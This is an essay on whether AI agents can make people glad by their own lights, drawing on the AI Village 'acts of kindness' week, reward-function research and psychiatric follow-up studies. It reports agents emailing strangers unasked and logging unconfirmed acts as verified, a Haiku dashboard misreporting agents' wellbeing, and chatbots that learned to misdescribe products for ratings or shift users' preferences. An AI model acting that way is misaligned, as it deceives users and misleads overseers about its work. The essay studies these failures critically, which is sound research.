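# Whether an AI agent can leave people better off by their own lights, and how anyone could tell

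## What an agent claims when it says people are glad of what it did

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on its own. It sends email, edits files, makes bookings and purchases, and posts online, often without a person approving each step. Its actions affect both people who asked for help and people who didn't. The developer, or the agent when reporting on its own work, may claim that people in either group are on the whole glad of what the agent did.

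An agent that says people are glad of what it did is appealing to an old standard in philosophy and economics, under which people are better off *by their own lights* if their own preferences or values favour the outcome, whatever an outsider thinks is good for them. This standard leaves a good deal open, because people change their minds, sometimes because of the very thing they are judging, and most never say what they think. An *intervention* here means anything an agent does that changes a person's situation, choices, beliefs or preferences, whether or not the person asked for it. The claim that people were glad turned out to be hard to support even for an intervention as small as a thank-you email.

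### A week of kindness in the AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run the AI Village since April 2025. In it, language models from several companies pursue a goal that the staff set, while the public watches. Each model has its own computer, internet access and email account. On 22 December 2025, the staff gave the ten agents then in the Village the goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. In their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the staff told the agents that an act would count only if they got confirmation that it was appreciated.

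Most of what followed was email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote first to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains the software library core-js, and sent eleven thank-you notes that day. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four. Over the next few days, notes also went to craft bloggers, Linus Torvalds and Geoffrey Hinton. Some programmers hide their email addresses on the code-hosting site GitHub, but Opus found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change shows its author's email.

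The agents also devised a procedure, "Law M", for proving that each email had been sent. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recovered the log for one email, a Christmas Day note to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. Opus clicked "send", saw Gmail's confirmation, checked that the count in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and found the email at the top, timed at 10:43 a.m. It then recorded the act as complete.

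These checks had no bearing on the condition in the opening message. A Sent folder does not show that an email arrived. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that Claude agents had attempted about 300 emails in earlier outreach, but only dozens got through because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. An email that arrives may still go unread, or be read and resented. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its note to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit. That was perhaps considerate, but it discouraged a reply, which was the one piece of evidence that would have let the act count.

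The project's narrative has 118 "verified" acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day, but there was only one confirmed warm reply, from Laurie Blake of the chair-caning business Caning Canada. Complaints followed. The software developer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Pike answered publicly in much stronger language, and added that he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

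Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this narrative, and the page warns of inaccuracies, of which there is at least one. The narrative puts the complaints at 18:10 on 25 December, but according to the log that Willison recovered, Opus did not email van Rossum until 18:28 on the narrative's clock (10:28 a.m. Pacific time). An agent also commented that the complaints vindicated a "new policy", which the staff announced only on the 26th, so the agents probably found the complaints that day. The figure of 157 also needs care, because it appears in a passage about Haiku and may be Haiku's own tally. Some of the week's acts were thanks to fellow agents, since one message celebrated that all nine "teammates" had received their appreciation. The narrative does not mention Pike.

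Tekofsky, writing for the project under her own name, confirms that some recipients saw the emails as spam and that the staff changed the agents' instructions afterwards. She also mentions that the agents answered viewers' requests and gave technical support that week, and some of that help may well have been welcome.

On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Thirty-seven minutes later the staff also ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub, which the agents had begun to prepare as a substitute. The agents spent the rest of the session on a field guide to "consent-centric kindness" and a web form through which people could ask for help.

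### The parts of the claim

Suppose an agent had ended the week by reporting that people were glad of its 157 acts of kindness. To check this, someone would have to answer six questions.

1. The intervention, meaning what exactly the person is supposed to be glad of. Pike's post attacked the email, and in the same breath the money and equipment that go into AI and what they do to society. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, answered a Christmas thank-you note signed "Claude Haiku 4.5" in public, writing as richhickey, in *Thanks AI!*, and most of his answer is a list of grievances against AI companies, from lost entry-level jobs to worse search results. (He does not name the Village, though the signature and the season fit.) Neither man was glad. How much of the displeasure belongs to the email and how much to the industry behind it is harder to say.

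2. The person. An act that thanks a fellow agent cannot make any human being glad, so it has no place in a count of people's gladness. And an email that does reach a person may land in a shared inbox, as the one to The Carpentries did, where several people each have their own view of it.

3. The time of judgement. A note can please someone at breakfast and annoy them by evening, once they learn that the same program wrote to scores of others. The opening message asked for confirmation and did not say when.

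4. The baseline, which is the course of events with which the result is compared. For an unsolicited email the obvious candidate is an inbox without it. Someone who compares the note with one that a human admirer might have written will judge it more harshly, and Willison's own objection leans that way: he holds that the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with humans.

5. The evidence, which can be anything from a recipient's words to a tick in the sender's spreadsheet.

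6. The sum. If one person is warmed, a few are furious and the rest say nothing, somebody has to decide how these combine, and whether benefits to others go in as well. Tom Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, quotes the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith on the general value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may be so, but the value goes to researchers and onlookers. It can't make a recipient glad, and it belongs in the sum only if the claim was about everyone affected.

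If a claim leaves one of these unspecified, two people can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the claim is true. That doesn't necessarily make the claim false.

### Reported and attributed gladness

The Village's most visible mistake was in how it handled the evidence. *Reported gladness* is what a person says or shows about whether they welcome an intervention. *Attributed gladness* is gladness that the agent, its developer or an observer ascribes to a person who has not expressed it. Nearly everything in the tally except Blake's reply is attributed rather than reported gladness.

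Suppose the 157 acts were emails to 157 different people. One recipient said they were glad, three (Abramov, van Rossum and Pike) said they were not, and the feelings of the other 153 are unknown. The share who were glad could then be anywhere from less than 1% to 98%, depending on the feelings attributed to those 153. The four known cases are a poor guide to the rest, because people who answer a stranger's email are unlikely to be typical of those who receive one.

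Attributing gladness to someone is reasonable when experience supports it. Someone who returns a lost wallet to its owner's letterbox can assume, without hearing back, that the owner would report being glad. An agent that thanks strangers in bulk has no such experience, and in the Village the predictions did badly when reports came in. The staff also misjudged the reaction. In a statement that Willison quotes, Binksmith thought the time lost to the emails would be "pretty minimal", but acknowledged that people had taken them worse than the team would have predicted.

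The project has since changed its procedure. In *How the AI Village works*, a set of questions and answers from June 2026, Binksmith explains that an agent must now submit the recipient and text of any unprompted message to the staff, who approve it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. He says this is because agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it at all. This is direct evidence, from people who watched the agents, that they attributed too much gladness to recipients. The staff are better judges, but they still rely on attributed gladness because they don't ask the recipients.

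A similar, later episode involved no human recipients. In July 2026 the Village's goal was to maximise the agents' own wellbeing. According to AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, another model-written profile that carries a warning, Haiku took this to mean running a dashboard, on which it reported between 22 and 40 agents as "healthy" with no burnout. Other agents objected. GPT-5.1 pointed out that page counts are not wellbeing. GPT-5.6 Terra asked repeatedly to be left out of the reports, but Haiku named it again, and apologised, at least five times. The dashboard continued to show agents as healthy, although the only reports available from them were complaints. Whether an agent has any wellbeing to report is a separate matter.

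People's reports of being glad can also be unreliable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which argues for a joint science of how AI systems alter what people want, notes that people may not state their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can change the answer. A polite recipient may thank an agent for a note that meant nothing to her. The usual alternative, looking at what people choose, requires its own assumptions, which need a separate section. Even a doubtful report has the advantage of coming from the person whose gladness is in question.

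*Gladness* here means a person's judgement, with feeling, that it is good that things went as they did and not otherwise. *Regret* is the opposite judgement, also with feeling, that things should have gone otherwise. Three related notions are easier to measure than gladness, so people tend to measure them instead.

People can feel pleasure at something without judging it to be good. A programmer could enjoy the compliments in a thank-you note and still think the note should never have been sent.

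Satisfaction is closer to gladness, but still differs from it. Franklin and colleagues report that psychologists separate a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. Satisfaction involves a desire, since the person has got something they wanted. People who are glad of what happened also prefer it to something else that might have happened. A traveller can be satisfied with the hotel an agent booked and still wish the agent had left the booking to him.

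Consent is permission given beforehand. Blake never asked for an email but seems to have been glad of it, and people agree every day to things they later regret. The rule of 26 December in effect replaced a test of appreciation with something close to a test of consent, because it let the agents write only to people who had written first. This protects strangers from being bothered, but it gives no way to tell whether the people who did write will be glad of the answer.

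### Notation for a person who changes

In the Village, the gladness was mostly missing. Cases where it is sincere but the agent produced it are harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health yields more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat better. So it soothes her and supports her eating fast food. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she gave the original instruction.

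A better survey would not settle this case, because both Alices could report honestly and still disagree. To model such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process. The standard model has states of the world $s$, actions $a$, probabilities for how an action leads from one state to the next, and one fixed function that scores each step. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total score. The extension lets the scoring change as the person changes, which requires three more pieces.

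The first is $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which covers whatever affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This definition is broad enough that even a thank-you email can change $\theta$, as one did when it made Pike furious.

Each $\theta$ comes with a *reward function* $R_\theta$, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person in that state of mind prefers them. The score $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ belongs to the step at time $t$ in which the action $a_t$ takes the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Actions can move the mind as well as the world, so the model gives probabilities for both together:

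$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The last element is a baseline, the do-nothing policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent never acts. The person's state of mind would still have changed without the agent, and each path it could have taken has some probability. The policy $\pi$ influences the person if the probabilities of those paths under $\pi$ differ from those under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. *Influence* is therefore a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Alice might have gone back to fast food without the agent, and that change would not count as influence.

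With these pieces the claim that an agent left someone better off by their own lights can be written in one line. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total, over all $H$ steps, of the scores that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to what happens under $\pi$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the score that $R_\theta$ gives the step at time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the ways things may go under $\pi$.

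The claim is then that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) > EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Most of the six parts appear in it. The policy is the intervention, the do-nothing policy is the baseline, the summation is a first answer to how things add up, and $\theta$ fixes the person and the time of judgement. Evidence has no symbol because Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions, and the ways they change, are already known, though in practice someone would have to learn them. The assumption is useful here because any remaining difficulty cannot come from ignorance of what people want.

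The difficulty that remains shows up in their smallest example. At each step an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then leaves him alone he goes back to his former self. In his natural state of mind Bob scores each exposure at −100. In the influenced state he scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, three exposures in a row come out like this:

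| Who scores the steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state of mind | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob in his influenced state of mind | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |

The system harmed Bob according to the first row and left him better off according to the other two. All three rows are calculated correctly, but the same event gets two scores when an intervention changes $\theta$.

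The numbers in the table give no reason to side with the natural Bob, though most readers will want to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same mathematics and make the influence look desirable. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with an exercise class that Bob dreads until he is used to it, many people would call the influence help, even though the table is the same.

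How the change came about may also matter. Franklin and colleagues hold that people have preferences about what their preferences should be and about the process that forms them, so someone can be content with a new taste and still object to having acquired it through manipulation. Carroll and colleagues concede that their notation can express this only indirectly. $R_\theta$ scores steps in the world and has no separate entry for the move from one $\theta$ to another. Doing nothing is easy to picture for an email, but they also concede that it can be hard to define for other systems, and that the choice of baseline raises further problems.

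So the line above has no definite meaning until the subscript is specified. It could be Bob's state of mind afterwards, his state of mind before, or the one he would reach with better information and time to think. Another option is to look for a rule that doesn't require choosing among them.

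## The view that the person afterwards is the judge

The simplest way to specify the subscript is to use the state of mind in which the person ends up. If the agent acts for $H$ steps, the judge is $\theta_H$, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues call this objective the final reward. The person as they are at the end scores everything that happened, including steps that an earlier self may have hated.

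### The case for the later self

Suppose a tenant lets an agent negotiate her rent. Beforehand, she has to guess how the landlord will react. A year later, she knows what she pays, whether she is still on good terms with the landlord, and whether the argument was worth it. People often misjudge what is good for them because they can't foresee what will happen, and by then she no longer has to. She also lives with the result, and it would be odd to tell her that the deal left her worse off because she would have disliked it a year earlier. An observer can also easily find out her verdict by asking her.

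The idea has a history in the ethics of paternalism, which concerns interference with people for their own good. In "Paternalism" (1972), Gerald Dworkin asks what limits a parent's authority over a child who objects. He treats each restriction as a wager that the child will later recognise it as wise, and calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent". Other writers call it *subsequent consent*. Both terms use "consent" loosely, since consent normally comes before the act and the grown child is approving of it afterwards. For adults, Dworkin relies instead on the restrictions that rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses.

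Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, applied the child's case to adults in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). Under his "thank-you theory", a court may commit someone to hospital if doctors can reliably diagnose a severe illness, the person is in serious distress, an effective treatment is available, the person refuses it because of the illness, and a reasonable person would accept it. Stone expected patients who recovered to be grateful.

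A parent or court deciding for someone can only predict that the person will be glad of the decision later. Psychiatry is one of the few fields in which researchers have gone back to check whether such predictions came true.

### What psychiatric patients say later

The largest set of answers comes from EUNOMIA, a European project that recruited involuntarily detained patients between 2003 and 2005. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed the records of 2,030 of them in ten countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked the patients to rate the admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). They reached 1,353 patients (66.7%), of whom 152 were still in hospital. Of the 1,353, 847 (62.6%) gave a rating above 5, which counted as approval. The other 506 were negative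 or neutral.

This gives Stone moderate support. Most of the patients who answered approved, though a doctor who had promised gratitude in every case would have been wrong about more than a third of them. Depending on the views of the 677 who did not answer, the share who approved could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Only about half the patients at each centre were eligible, and about 48% of those agreed to take part. After non-response, the people interviewed at three months were roughly one in six of all patients. Someone who resents a hospital is presumably less likely to join a study run there, so the true approval rate may well be lower than 62.6%.

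An English study by Priebe and co-authors followed patients for longer. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study that summarises it, reports that the researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients from 22 hospitals in the first week. Of those interviewed again a year later, 40% felt that the admission had been justified. The summary says that 96 patients were interviewed again, which may be a misprint for a larger figure. If 96 is right, the 40% represents about 38 people, and nearly nine in ten of the original patients had dropped out.

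The two studies covered different patients in different countries, so they don't show that approval fades between three months and a year. Katsakou and Priebe reviewed 18 studies of involuntary admission and found that the share of patients who later viewed it favourably ranged from about a third to about four fifths. Results from smaller surveys fall within that range. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, 19 (67.9%) of the people admitted on a prefectural governor's order thought their admission had been necessary.

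Some of this approval was there from the start. In the Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. In a subsample of 59 of the English patients, 25.4% had felt on admission that it was necessary. A patient who approves at three months may have changed their mind, or may never have objected much. Only patients who changed their minds support a theory about overriding refusals, and they can't be identified from a single follow-up interview.

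Patients can also call an admission necessary without being glad of it. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports from interviews that many patients acknowledged in retrospect that they had needed inpatient or involuntary care, particularly to restore their nutrition, but their overall view of inpatient treatment was still negative. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* describes research that sorted involuntary patients' later accounts of their admission. Some saw it as a "necessary emergency brake", some as an "unnecessary overreaction", and others as a "practice in need of improvement". The last group might rate it above or below 5.

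Patients' later approval also depended on how staff had treated them. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% later approved of the admission, compared with 64.6% of the rest. After McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for illness, country and other differences, the odds of approval were about a third lower for those given forced medication. They found no such link for seclusion or physical restraint, but only 84 patients had been secluded, so they could easily have missed a link with seclusion. A patient may therefore approve of being admitted but resent being medicated by force, and a question about "the admission" alone would combine both judgements in one answer.

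### Letting raters see what happened

Chatbot developers also have to decide when to ask. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a chatbot's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. People usually give their ratings after the conversation but before its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that raters are therefore scoring a prediction that the chatbot's own words have shaped. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by describing a television as better than it is, because the customer rates the assistant before using the television.

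In a shortened form of their notation, let $EU(s)$ be how well things can be expected to go for the user from situation $s$, by the user's own preferences. The two ways of rating are then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[EU(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s)\right].$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the situation when the conversation ends, and $P^W$ is the estimate from a *world model*, a separate model that predicts outcomes. The chatbot can change $b$ by talking, but it cannot change $P^W$ if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot exploit them by misleading the user.

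Seeing more of the consequences helps a rater compare two policies. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the error in the comparison is at most $\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and scores between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when the rater sees none of the consequences, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

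In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a user with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products and then buys one or none. The world model supplies the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K. A rater who knows the outcomes then compares this chatbot's service with another's, and the comparisons are used for training. At this stage, Liang and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the user, the rater and the world model, with no human participants. In all ten scenarios they checked, Llama's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people.

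When the simulated rater judged straight after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the user's results got worse, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products met the 8K requirement when none did. When the rater judged with hindsight, both ratings and results improved.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is calculated from the returns. True utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

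| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost the same. Afterwards the ratings differed by more than a point on a five-point scale. This supports treating the later self as a judge of advice, though the setting was artificial. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the "regret" was a decision to return a product that existed only in the scenario. The requirement also stayed the same. A participant who had to find an 8K television still needed one at the second rating, so the outcome could change only their beliefs. Agents that act on people's lives for months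 will sometimes change their preferences as well.

### An agent can produce the gladness it needs

Bob's preferences do change. Each exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 for him before he is influenced and +100 afterwards. In the simplified version of his case above, doing nothing scored zero. Carroll and colleagues give more exact scores for a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical. Applied to Bob, those scores make doing nothing worth +10 to him in his natural state and −100 in his influenced state, in which he wants the material and resents going without it.

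Suppose first that the system adds up Bob's scores as he goes, using his state of mind at the start of each step. Constant exposure costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one, for a total of $100(H-2)$. Leaving him alone earns $10H$. Exposure wins when

$$100(H-2) > 10H, \quad \text{that is, when } H > 2.2.$$

With one or two steps, the system should leave Bob alone, but with three or more it should convert him and keep him converted. Under the final reward, it should convert him even with fewer than three steps.

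| Steps | Scores as he goes: expose | Scores as he goes: do nothing | Final Bob's scores: expose | Final Bob's scores: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +10 | +100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 | +200 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 | +300 | +30 |

The running total counts Bob's original objection, though later reward can outweigh it. The final reward leaves the objection out, because Bob no longer holds it by the end. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe the final reward as giving the agent "carte blanche" to influence people.

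The running total also fails more generally. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible states of mind, where the agent can cause an irreversible change from the first to the second. They prove that if the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the running total will cause the change, whether or not it is good for the person.

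A defender of the running total might say that if the natural Bob objects so strongly, his score of −100 should become more negative the more time lies ahead. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

This can happen even if the agent wants nothing from Bob, as long as it is scored by a standard it can change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of an agent on a small grid that has to ask a parent whether to pursue a banker's career or a doctor's. Success is worth 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, so an agent that can influence the answer gains by steering it towards banker. The paper calls such an agent "riggable", and its experiments illustrate agents that learn the wrong thing, go through the steps of learning what they already know,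 or refuse to learn at all.

One reply is to ask the person later. Suppose the system exposes Bob twice and then has to leave him alone for one step before anyone asks. By then he has returned to his natural state, in which he scores the two exposures at −200 and the quiet step at +10, so the system would have done better to leave him alone throughout. A cooling-off period is easy to add and would catch influence that wears off, but not influence that lasts. An agent that chooses when to ask can also pick a moment when the person is likely to answer in its favour.

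Another reply, adapted from RLHS, is to let a rater whom the agent has not influenced judge the outcome. Such a rater might well object after seeing a simulation of Bob's conversion. But the rater would be judging by their own standards, and the claim was that Bob is better off by his. If Bob himself is the rater, hindsight doesn't help, because he has seen all the consequences and likes them.

### Gladness that comes from attachment

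Even sincere gladness that wasn't produced by manipulation can be poor evidence that the act was right. The best-known case is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think she had good reason to wait. But she loves her son once he is born, and she will probably be glad that she had him.

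Parfit asked whether anyone is worse off, given that the boy would otherwise not exist. Elizabeth Harman discusses the mother's gladness in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). People often reason that they should do something because they'll be glad they did. Harman accepts that this is often sensible, but it would be a bad argument for the girl. Harman also discusses parents who could have their deaf baby's hearing restored. If they decline, they may later be glad they did, because they love the child as he turned out and would not want him to be different. The same child exists either way, so the puzzle about who would have existed doesn't arise, yet the reasoning still looks bad.

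Harman argues that the mother's later preference is reasonable but does not show that early motherhood was the better choice. She has become attached to her son, and that attachment gives her a reason to prefer the past that produced him. At 14 she had no such attachment, so the fact that she would later form one gave her no reason to choose early motherhood.

The same structure can arise in what agents do for people. Imagine an agent that applies for a job in another city on someone's behalf, and she takes it. Five years later she has friends there and a partner, and she would not undo the move. Had the agent let the vacancy pass, she might have had other friends and another partner, and be just as unwilling to give those up. Write $A$ for moving and $B$ for staying, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for her state of mind after each. Then

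$$EU_{\theta_A}(A) > EU_{\theta_A}(B) \quad \text{and} \quad EU_{\theta_B}(B) > EU_{\theta_B}(A).$$

Each course of events produces a person who prefers it to the other. Bob's case has this form too, since the natural Bob prefers being left alone and the influenced Bob prefers exposure. When both inequalities hold, the person would have been glad afterwards whichever course the agent took, so her being glad cannot be a reason to choose one over the other.

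Defenders of the later self can reply that they only claimed she is glad by her own lights, and that an observer shouldn't discount the part of her gladness that comes from loving someone. That seems right as far as it goes. Harman doesn't dispute that she is glad, only that her gladness shows the agent was right to act as it did. But the more easily people adapt to whatever happens to them, the less credit an agent deserves for their being glad.

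A more useful reply is to ask the later self whether the decision was right, as well as whether they are glad of it. R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), argues that someone who wholeheartedly affirms a person or project in their life is drawn into affirming whatever was necessary for it, including objectionable things. The young mother therefore can't, on balance, wish that she had waited, but she can still judge that having a child at 14 was the wrong decision. The EUNOMIA interviewers came close to the question about the decision when they asked whether the admission had been right or wrong. Asking both questions takes almost no extra effort, and a gap between the answers suggests that attachment accounts for some of the gladness.

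The objection also has a limited range, and matters most for jobs, homes, relationships and children. People take time to become attached to something, and they are unlikely to become attached to a thank-you email or an unsuitable television.

### Discounting the endorsement that the agent caused

If the trouble with Bob's verdict is that the system produced it, one remedy is to count only the endorsement that would have existed anyway. Carroll and colleagues call a version of this the *natural shifts* reward. It scores each step by the states of mind the person might have been in at that moment had the agent done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

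$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Without the system, Bob would stay in his natural state, so every exposure scores −100, every step without one scores +10, and the system leaves him alone. If people change their minds, the rule uses their new preferences, as long as they would have changed without the agent.

Carroll and colleagues' second example, whose numbers match Bob's, shows the drawback of the natural shifts reward. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for the times when she is tired. The natural shifts reward gives the same result as in Bob's case, so the trainer has to stay silent. Under this reward, an agent gets no credit for improving what people want. The reward doesn't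 prevent all harmful influence either. If the undisturbed person longs for a way of life that they would hate once they were in it, the agent can be rewarded for steering them there.

The rule would especially undermine the thank-you theory. Suppose a patient refuses treatment because of a delusion, recovers under treatment, and is grateful. Without the treatment he might still be refusing, so the rule would discount his gratitude, which Stone relied on. It would also discount a pupil's gratitude to a teacher who taught her to love a subject. A useful rule would have to be narrower, discounting endorsement only when the agent brought it about in the wrong way.

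### Correcting an error or wanting something new

One way to draw that line is to ask whether the later verdict corrects a mistake or expresses a new preference. A child thinks that eating a whole bag of sweets would be wonderful, eats them, feels sick, and no longer thinks so. He may have been wrong about what he would enjoy, or the stomach ache may have changed what he wants. Both descriptions fit what happened, but his later view has authority over his earlier one only if he was wrong about what he would enjoy.

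A rough test is whether the facts alone would have changed the earlier self's verdict. The shopper in the RLHS study easily passes, because she would not have bought the television had she known it lacked 8K, so her later complaint reflects her earlier preferences too. Bob fails the test. In his natural state he rejects the exposures even for a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist, so he has already taken into account that he would come to like them. His conversion presumably also gave him false beliefs, and he might lose some of his new enthusiasm if they were corrected. His later verdict would then be mistaken, although anyone who says so is appealing to the judgment of a better-informed Bob rather than that of the later Bob.

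In practice the two kinds of change are hard to separate. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call it a change of preference when only someone's beliefs about the world have changed. But methods that learn reward functions from feedback pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences, and there is no reliable way to separate them afterwards. The test is hard to apply to Diana's case for another reason. On the couch, she may know every fact about exercise and still not know how it will feel to be up and moving. If the nudge shows her something that words could not, her later verdict is a correction. If it only changes her mood, the tired Diana and the energised Diana want different things, and the energised Diana's verdict has no special authority just because it comes later.

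Stone's patients fail the simple form of the test, since someone may have explained the facts to them before admission without persuading them. The theory replaces the test with a diagnosis, in which doctors judge that the illness caused the refusal and that the recovered patient speaks for the person as they were before the illness. This may often be true, but 37% of the EUNOMIA patients who answered did not approve of their admission even three months later. A doctor could say that these patients are still too ill to see that they needed help, and may be right about some of them. But if doctors count every thank-you as confirmation and every complaint as a symptom, no patient's answer could show that the admission was wrong. An agent's claim to have helped people becomes untestable in the same way if it takes complaints to mean that people do not yet see that it helped them.

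## The view that the person beforehand is the judge

An agent can shape what people think of an act by performing it, so one remedy is to fix the judge before the agent does anything. The subscript becomes $\theta_0$, the person's state of mind at the start, and the claim that the agent left someone better off becomes

$$EU_{\theta_0}(\pi) > EU_{\theta_0}(\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Carroll and colleagues call the objective that matches this view the initial reward. It scores every step by the standards the person held at the start, even steps they live through after those standards have changed.

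Part of the case for this view is that preferences someone held before an act cannot be a product of that act. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist doesn't change the natural Bob's scores, so the system gains nothing by it. Attachment can't distort the judgment either, because the woman who might move to another city has not yet met the friends and partner who would later make her glad she went.

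The view also rests on a person's authority to decide where she lives. If an agent moved her without asking, it would have made a decision that was hers to make, even if it had predicted her answer correctly and she ended up in the same flat on the same salary as if it had asked. Asking first also lets her refuse before the move happens.

Both arguments need a qualification, because the agent may have shaped the preferences a person holds before it acts. An assistant that has worked with someone for a year has probably helped to form the preferences it now consults, and even a new one can influence an answer by how it describes the options. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on immediate ratings, and the chatbots got people to buy televisions by misdescribing them. The buyers agreed beforehand, but on the basis of false descriptions.

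### Consent, standing instructions and presumed consent

A traveller who looks at a fare and tells the agent to buy it has given actual consent. Such consent is the best evidence of what someone wanted beforehand, but it covers the act only as the person understood it. If the ticket is non-refundable and the agent never mentioned this, the traveller's "yes" does not settle whether he agreed to what happened.

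A standing instruction covers cases that have not yet come up. Most are routine, such as "always book an aisle seat", and people expect to be able to change them. But some people want an instruction to hold even if they later change their minds. Alice, for example, told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to.

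Whether this view sides with the young Russian and the first Alice depends on when "beforehand" is. Suppose Alice now asks for a burger. She is the later Alice relative to when she set up the assistant, but she is also Alice before the assistant places or refuses the order, and she wants the burger. Carroll and colleagues use her case to show that it may be unclear whether an assistant should respect the original preference or the current Alice's autonomy. Alice could have reduced the difficulty by saying how the instruction may end, for instance that she can cancel it with a day's notice. She could then cancel it after a real change of mind, but a passing craving would not undo it.

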